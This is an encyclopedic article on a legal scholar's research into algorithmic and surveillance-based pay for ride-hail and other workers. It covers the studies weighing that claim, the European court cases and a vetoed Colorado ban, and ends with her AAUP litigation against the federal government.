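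The economists attribute the gender pay gap to drivers' preferences and constraints. Dubal replies that the gap results from Uber's choice of a pay formula that rewards speed and experience. The two explanations are compatible, but hers matters legally because, under US employment law, a pay rule that disadvantages women can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to. That law protects only employees. The study came out before Uber introduced upfront fares in the United States, so it can't show that Uber personalizes them.

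Dubal also cites the study's finding that hourly earnings fall slightly as a driver works more hours in a week, which matches what her drivers told her. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*. They used a 2021 survey in which Chicago drivers who worked longer weeks reported higher hourly pay. The survey had nearly 3,000 usable answers to most questions, but it relies on drivers' own estimates, and the researchers say they could not separate discrimination from other causes.

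Binns and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, conducted the largest outside study of Uber's pay records in Britain. With Worker Info Exchange, they used data protection law to obtain records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which separates the driver's pay from the passenger's fare, in London in February 2023 and across the country by that summer. The inflation-adjusted pay figures in the table compare the year before the change with the year after. The last row compares January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024.

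| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Fares minus driver pay, per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Uber's mean share stayed at 25 percent, but the company took more than half of the fare on some trips and lost money on others. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

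Hourly pay fell by 14 percent counting waiting time, but by only 3 percent without it. Most of the loss came from longer waits, and drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently recruited many more. Binns and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand or in the number of drivers. Their volunteers had signed up with a campaigning group, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers.

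The researchers also tried to predict the pay for each trip from more than 60 details, such as distance, duration and time of day. A model built on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, so what drivers had learned about good and bad jobs stopped being useful. But a model built on 2023 trips accounted for 89 percent of the variation in pay in 2024. If Uber were adjusting fares heavily for each driver, facts about the trip should not predict pay that well. Small adjustments could still be hidden in the remaining 11 percent, because most of the variation comes from differences in trip length.

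Direct evidence of personalized pay would be two drivers with different histories getting different offers for the same trip. Dubal cites driver-recorded videos that come close, in which people sitting next to each other received different base pay for an identical ride. The videos show that offers differ between individuals, but not why.

In *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a preliminary draft, UC Irvine economist Kala (2026) studies how Uber's upfront fares affected drivers' pay. She uses data on 1.9 million US trips by 647 drivers and estimates the effect from differences in when Uber introduced the fares in each place. The change cut base pay by about $1 a trip, or 6.3 percent. Drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more, about another $14 a month for each 10 percentage points by which their rejection rate was lower. Kala interprets this as a sign that Uber learns who will accept less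 and offers them less.

The pattern also fits a simpler explanation. If Uber makes every driver the same mixture of good and bad offers, undemanding drivers will earn less per completed trip on average because they accept bad offers that choosy drivers turn down. Kala's data do not include rejected offers, which makes it hard to tell the two explanations apart. Fourteen dollars is also less than 1 percent of the average driver's monthly earnings in her sample. There is now some evidence of personalized base pay, but the effect looks small and its cause is uncertain. Dubal's broader claim, that opaque formulas give drivers different and unpredictable hourly pay for similar work, has much better support.

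### Transparency, cooperatives and a ban

Drivers have made some progress in getting companies to disclose their hidden pay formulas. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled that Uber must explain how it uses drivers' data to set pay. Dubal supports such cases but thinks they achieve too little. A company can change its formula faster than a court can order it to reveal the old one, and a driver who understands the formula still has no power to change it.

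A 2022 White House document on the public's rights over automated systems described Amazon delivery drivers who lost bonuses because a camera penalized them when other cars cut them off. Dubal argues that correcting such errors would leave in place a system that makes people's pay depend on constant monitoring.

Other drivers have pooled their own records in data cooperatives. One of these, Driver's Seat, helped produce the $6.20-an-hour estimate of California drivers' earnings. Dubal values such work but notes that what members learn goes out of date when the app changes, and that selling the pooled data may harm other people later. She also points out that Driver's Seat relied on a data broker, Argyle, to collect the records automatically, so Argyle held workers' income histories and could sell them to insurers or lenders.

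She proposes a ban that workers could not sign away. In one version, a ride-hail company could base pay only on distance, driving time, location and time of day, on top of a uniform minimum for every hour worked. Fares could still rise on a busy Saturday night, but equally for everyone. She cites as a partial precedent the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, which limits a seller's freedom to charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods.

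Dubal leaves the scope of the ban open. It might apply only to companies that dominate their market, as Teachout has suggested, or to every industry. It might allow bonuses if all workers got the same offer, or forbid digital bonuses altogether. The strictest version would cover many ordinary incentive schemes. Any version would also require the transparency she finds insufficient, because an inspector can't detect personalized pay without seeing the offers.

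Kala objects that a blanket ban could make the market less efficient. She estimates that upfront fares lowered what passengers paid by $2.88 a trip and shortened drivers' waits by 1.68 minutes. At her sample's average trip and waiting times, the shorter wait would make up for most of the $1 pay cut, leaving base pay per hour only about 1 percent lower. She would prefer to tax the platforms' profits and give the money to drivers, or to encourage competitors. Dubal's narrower ban might keep some of the efficiency gains, since it would still let fares vary by place and time.

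In June 2022 three drivers, backed by Rideshare Drivers United, filed *Gill v. Uber* against Uber and Lyft in San Francisco. They argued that if drivers really are independent businesses, the companies break California antitrust law by fixing the prices those businesses charge. They asked the court to stop the companies from using hidden pay algorithms instead of clear rates per mile, minute or trip.

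The case went to federal court and back before a judge sent it to private arbitration in June 2023. Koenig (2023) reported in *Opting Out From Some Arb Doesn't Spare Uber, Lyft Drivers* that the three drivers had opted out of some of the companies' arbitration agreements but not all. They dropped the case in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in California Drop Wage Price-Fixing Suit* (2024), without a ruling on whether the pay system was lawful.

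## Work at UC Irvine and the AAUP, 2024 to 2026

In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court ordered Uber to explain its pay system and, on the same day, ruled against a competitor, Ola. In *Data Laws at Work*, an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, Dubal (2025) concludes that drivers gained little from the two rulings, and that legislatures should ban some uses of workers' data instead of giving workers a right to ask about them.

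### What European law gives workers

Workers in the European Union can draw on three data laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers consumers and workers. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive date from 2024. The directive covers only platform workers, whom companies manage through an app.

| Law | What workers get | What Dubal finds missing |
|---|---|---|
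| GDPR | Copies of their data, the logic behind automated decisions, and a human role in decisions that seriously affect them | Workers have to ask, and often have to sue |
| AI Act | Notice that their employer uses a high-risk AI system on them; risk testing by the system's maker | No duty to explain how the system sets pay, and no standard for harm at work |
| Platform Work Directive | Notice of the main factors behind pay and the allocation of jobs; limits on using data about emotions, private conversations and union membership | Companies may still set pay by algorithm |

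Dubal objects that these laws treat workers much like shoppers. A shopper who dislikes a website's data policy can go elsewhere, but a worker who refuses monitoring usually has to quit. Employers also have a legal right to direct the work. A worker who fears dismissal is unlikely to formally demand the company's pay formula.

The directive deals with part of this. It does not rely on workers consenting freely, it forbids retaliation, and it requires companies to provide information without being asked. Companies must also assess their systems every two years and share the results. But they do the assessments themselves, and a system that makes pay unpredictable could pass, because unpredictable pay above the minimum wage is generally legal.

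When Dubal wrote, the AI Act's rules for makers of workplace systems were due to apply in August 2026, and member states had until late 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only the GDPR had a record she could judge, so her assessment of the other two is a forecast.

### The Ola and Uber cases

Much of that record comes from James Farrar, a British driver who sued Uber in 2016 for misclassification. Uber argued that he ran his own business and produced data showing that in one week he had worked 91 hours and declined 60 percent of the rides it sent him. Farrar then found a document from when he joined, in which 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour counted as productive, or about 127 to 137 trips in 91 hours. He had done far more. He won after five years and founded Worker Info Exchange.

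The group and a drivers' union supported three drivers whom Ola had terminated. In June 2020 they asked Ola for each driver's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and for the logic it used to allocate trips. Ola argued that the law applied only if it made automated decisions based on the score. The Amsterdam appeals court held that the score was itself an automated decision because it had significant effects on the driver. It ordered Ola to disclose the score's main criteria and the role each played.

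One advocate told Dubal that the data Ola then handed over was "horse shit". The data took a great deal of analysis to interpret, and the rules had changed in the three years since the request. Dubal also quotes a list of factors Ola uses to allocate work, which includes cancellation history and the car's fuel type but gives no weights. However, the list comes from an Ola privacy notice dated July 2018, two years before the drivers made their request, so it isn't evidence of what the court order produced.

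Eight other drivers asked Uber how it set their pay and matched them with passengers. Uber argued that drivers who knew this could get around the system. The court rejected that defense, but by January 2025 Uber had paid the drivers penalties instead of giving them an adequate explanation.

The drivers never got the explanation, so the Uber case is better evidence that disclosure is hard to enforce than that it is useless. A company willing to pay penalties for keeping its formula secret might also pay them for breaking a ban. The data requests still helped a few drivers get their jobs back and produced evidence of how closely the companies control the work, which drivers can use in lawsuits over employment status.

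### Rules that compare workers with each other

Dubal also doubts that transparency would help workers even if companies complied. Algorithms often judge workers against one another, so knowing the rule may not help anyone satisfy it. She cites leaked Amazon documents indicating that the company's system terminated warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom 25 percent. Every worker can in principle meet a fixed quota, such as 100 items an hour, but if Amazon dismisses the slowest quarter, 25 workers out of 100 are always at risk. Publishing that rule just gives every worker a reason to work faster.

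A California law shows how such a rule can escape a disclosure requirement. The law requires warehouse employers to give workers their quotas in writing, and in 2024 the state's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for violating it. Amazon responded that it has no quotas and evaluates individual performance, partly by comparing it with that of the whole site. But managers ranked workers long before machine learning, so a law aimed only at algorithms would not cover the older practice.

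Dubal models her proposal on the minimum wage, which prohibits low pay instead of requiring employers to disclose it. She would ban the use of automated systems to set wages, decide the rules for termination or fire anyone. She would also require employers to disclose their systems without being asked and submit to outside audits, and would allow private lawsuits against them. Taken literally, the ban on automated wage-setting would stop an app from calculating every driver's fare at the same published rate per mile, which her 2023 proposal would have allowed.

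Ifeoma Ajunwa, another law professor, published *AI and Captured Capital* in the same collection of essays. As a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains, Ajunwa regards workers' data as capital. Companies collect it under pressure and use it to improve systems that may eventually replace the workers. She would give workers a continuing property right in the value of that data, and proposes three ways to do it:

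- a stake in the company with a say in its governance, like an investor's;
- collective licenses, similar to those under which actors let studios use their likeness;
- a fund that pays workers a steady income, run by the International Labour Organization or a nonprofit.

The reviewer would like more of both approaches and calls Dubal's the more traditional, "privacy-oriented" one. That label doesn't fit very well, because Dubal argues that wage security matters more to workers than privacy does.

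The two proposals address different harms. A driver who was paid for her data would still not know what she would earn next week, and an employer could go on using the data to set her pay. A ban on automated pay-setting would not compensate a worker whose records had trained her replacement. Ajunwa's proposals also need someone to value each worker's contribution, which is difficult when the data is useful mainly in bulk.

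### Looking for surveillance pay outside ride-hail

Dubal's evidence for algorithmic wage discrimination came from app-based work. In 2025, she and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón looked for signs of such discrimination among ordinary employers. They published the results in Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*. There they also call the practice "surveillance pay", a newer name that stresses the monitoring behind it.

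They started with 500 vendors that market machine-learning products for managing workers. After rating the vendors for risk, they identified 20 whose products they considered highly likely to generate surveillance pay. Five of the 20 make products for customer service, four for health care, one for local delivery and one for manufacturing. The other nine sell across industries, including retail, finance and education. Sixteen of the 20 link their products to payroll or human resources systems. Most of the products don't show workers any of the data or reasoning behind their pay, and only a few let them contest a decision.

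Dubal and Negrón inferred risk from what the products can do and did not observe anyone's pay. The 20 vendors are 4 percent of the 500 screened, but that share is a poor guide to how many workers are affected, because one vendor may have three clients and another three thousand. They name Intuit, Salesforce, Colgate-Palmolive and Freddie Mac among the employers that use such tools. But a company can buy software that scores phone calls and use it only for training, and a link to a human resources system could involve only a shared list of staff.

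Some of the audit's inferences are weakly supported. Dubal and Negrón note that the products of one group of vendors, including Insightful and Netomi, are not integrated into pay systems based on performance measures, but they suspect that customers use them to influence pay. They also include Level AI and Uniphore in this group, though they had just described those vendors' products as very likely to result in automated wage calculations. As a recent example from outside gig work, they cite LuLaRoe, a clothing company that changed its bonus rules without warning, but they don't say that an algorithm was involved. The audit is useful mainly as a list of products to investigate. Showing that the practice has spread would require payroll records or interviews with people whose pay these products affect.

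Their proposed law distinguishes products that set a framework for a whole workforce, such as pay bands or bonus tiers, from products that calculate one person's pay, for instance by cutting a call-center agent's bonus after software scores her calls poorly. Dubal and Negrón would prefer to ban the use of real-time data to automate either. As a fallback, they suggest banning only the automated calculation of individual pay, for contractors as well as employees. The broader ban would seem to cover even an ordinary sales commission, if payroll software calculates it as each sale goes through.

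### Colorado's attempt at a ban

Colorado's legislature passed a narrower ban, House Bill 26-1210, in May 2026. The Senate voted 19 to 15 for the bill, and the House approved the final version 41 to 23, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2.

The bill would have prohibited companies from using "surveillance data" to set individual prices or wages by algorithm. It defined this as data related to people's personal characteristics, online behavior or biometrics that is obtained by observing them or drawing inferences about them. The bill was aimed at practices such as offering one driver $12 for a trip and another $10 for the same trip because the second driver has a record of accepting low offers. A Denver Post report in the Miami Herald said the bill would have applied to Uber and Lyft. A higher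 rate for every driver in a busy area would probably have remained legal, since it does not depend on who the driver is.

The definition also covered data about a group or tier that a person belongs to. Dubal had asked for this in her essay on European law, because a company that sorts drivers into bands can argue that it no longer uses anyone's personal data.

Colorado's bill left more room for incentive pay than the ban Dubal and Negrón proposed. An employer could still have varied wages by seniority or by the tasks a worker had to perform, if it told workers beforehand what data it considered and how. A call center, for example, might have kept a disclosed bonus for the number of calls handled. Dubal and Negrón would forbid that bonus if software calculated it from live data.

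Dubal had campaigned for state laws of this kind. In February 2025, Dubal and Teachout joined thirteen organizations in a report calling for a ban, *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *ICYMI* (2025) promoted the report as a framework for states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the thirteen, testified for the Colorado bill. This connects the campaign with the bill, but it isn't evidence that Dubal helped write the bill.

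Most of the opposition concerned consumer prices. In his veto letter, quoted in The Colorado Sun (2026), Polis objected that the bill would cover any technology that incidentally influenced a price or wage, and would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices." According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing* (2026), he also worried that the bill could outlaw harmless discounts that the legislature had failed to list. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce said the bill put promotions and loyalty pricing at legal risk. In *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce extended the complaint to pay, warning that the bill defined surveillance data broadly enough to include common compensation tools.

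EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replies that the bill had carefully written exemptions for discounts. They covered loyalty programs, bulk purchases and offers to broad groups such as teachers, so the familiar examples were fairly safe. But Polis had a point about new kinds of discount, because a company would have had to show that its offer fit a listed exemption.

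His case against the wage provisions was weaker. He pointed to another bill he had signed, SB 26-189, which he said would give workers more transparency when automated tools led to an unfair wage. In her essay on the European cases, Dubal largely argues that transparency isn't enough.

Representative Javier Mabrey, a sponsor of the bill, said that nearly 80 percent of Coloradans supported a ban, but his figure was for prices, not wages. Common Dreams reported that he promised to bring the bill back in the next session. Maryland had recently enacted a law on surveillance pricing in grocery stores that does not cover wages. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gov. Polis's Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech* also criticizes the Maryland law for a loophole based on consumers' consent.

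### General counsel of the AAUP

Dubal probably became general counsel of the AAUP in late 2024. The association's magazine, *Academe*, published the announcement, AAUP's *New General Counsel*, in its Winter 2025 issue. Her first term was to end in 2026, but AAUP's *Elected Leaders* now lists her as general counsel until 2028, so the association has renewed it.

The general counsel works with the AAUP's legal staff, advises on higher education law and prepares amicus briefs, which give a court the views of an organization that isn't a party to the case. Dubal also chairs the litigation committee, which recommends whether to file such briefs. She makes the final decision jointly with the president and the general secretary, according to AAUP's *Advisory Committees*.

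Since January 2025, the AAUP has mostly taken part in lawsuits as a party. Dubal told the Law and Society Association in March 2026 that the AAUP had sued the federal government nine times in 2025. Three months later, her report to AAUP members, *AAUP Legal Update* (Dubal, 2026), put the number at eight, with three more suits in 2026.

The AAUP, three of its campus chapters and the Middle East Studies Association filed *AAUP v. Rubio* on March 25, 2025, to challenge the arrest, detention and deportation of noncitizen students and faculty who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protest. After a trial that July, Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, found that officials had pursued such a policy to chill pro-Palestinian speech and criticism of Israel. He held that the policy violated the First Amendment by discriminating against a viewpoint and was arbitrary under the law governing federal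 agencies. The plaintiffs obtained a declaratory judgment, a formal ruling that the policy is unconstitutional.

The government has appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, and filed another brief there on October 29, 2026, so Judge Young's ruling was still under challenge in late October. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the brief's title as *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), a title federal courts use when both sides have appealed.

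*AAUP v. Trump* concerns federal funding for the University of California, Dubal's employer. The AAUP and a coalition of campus unions argued that the administration was using funding cuts to suppress speech it disliked and force an end to diversity programs. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction that bars the administration from freezing the university's federal funds, or threatening to do so, while the case continues. In her June 2026 report, Dubal said the injunction was still helping the university, which the Justice Department had sued twice since the order. She did not mention an appeal.

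The AAUP's results in other cases were mixed. It sued alongside its Harvard faculty chapter and other unions over nearly $2.2 billion in grants, and the court permanently barred the government from retaliating against the university for protected speech. At Columbia, the government cut about $400 million and the university agreed to its demands. The AAUP sued there too, but later asked for the case to be dismissed without a ruling on its merits. Dubal acknowledged "procedural ups and downs" in another suit over executive orders against diversity programs.

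In these cases, as in her early work for Muslim Americans in San Francisco, Dubal opposed federal agencies over political speech and surveillance. An injunction restricts what the defendant can do next, unlike the back pay in the misclassification suits she criticized in 2017. Even so, she told AAUP members that litigation could only create "breathing room" and that "courts cannot build chapters."

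### Present posts and the book

Dubal remains a professor of law at UC Irvine. She is also a trustee of the Law and Society Association (class of 2026) and a board member of the Public Rights Project, a civil rights organization. She told the association that she spends most of her time teaching, researching and organizing with gig workers and faculty, and that many faculty are gig workers themselves.

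The Law and Society Association's *2026 Board of Trustees* describes Dubal as completing a book on San Francisco's drivers, but gives no title, publisher or date. The book draws on a decade of research among taxi and ride-hail drivers, and reconsiders how low-income immigrants and workers from racial minorities respond to changes in technology and regulation.
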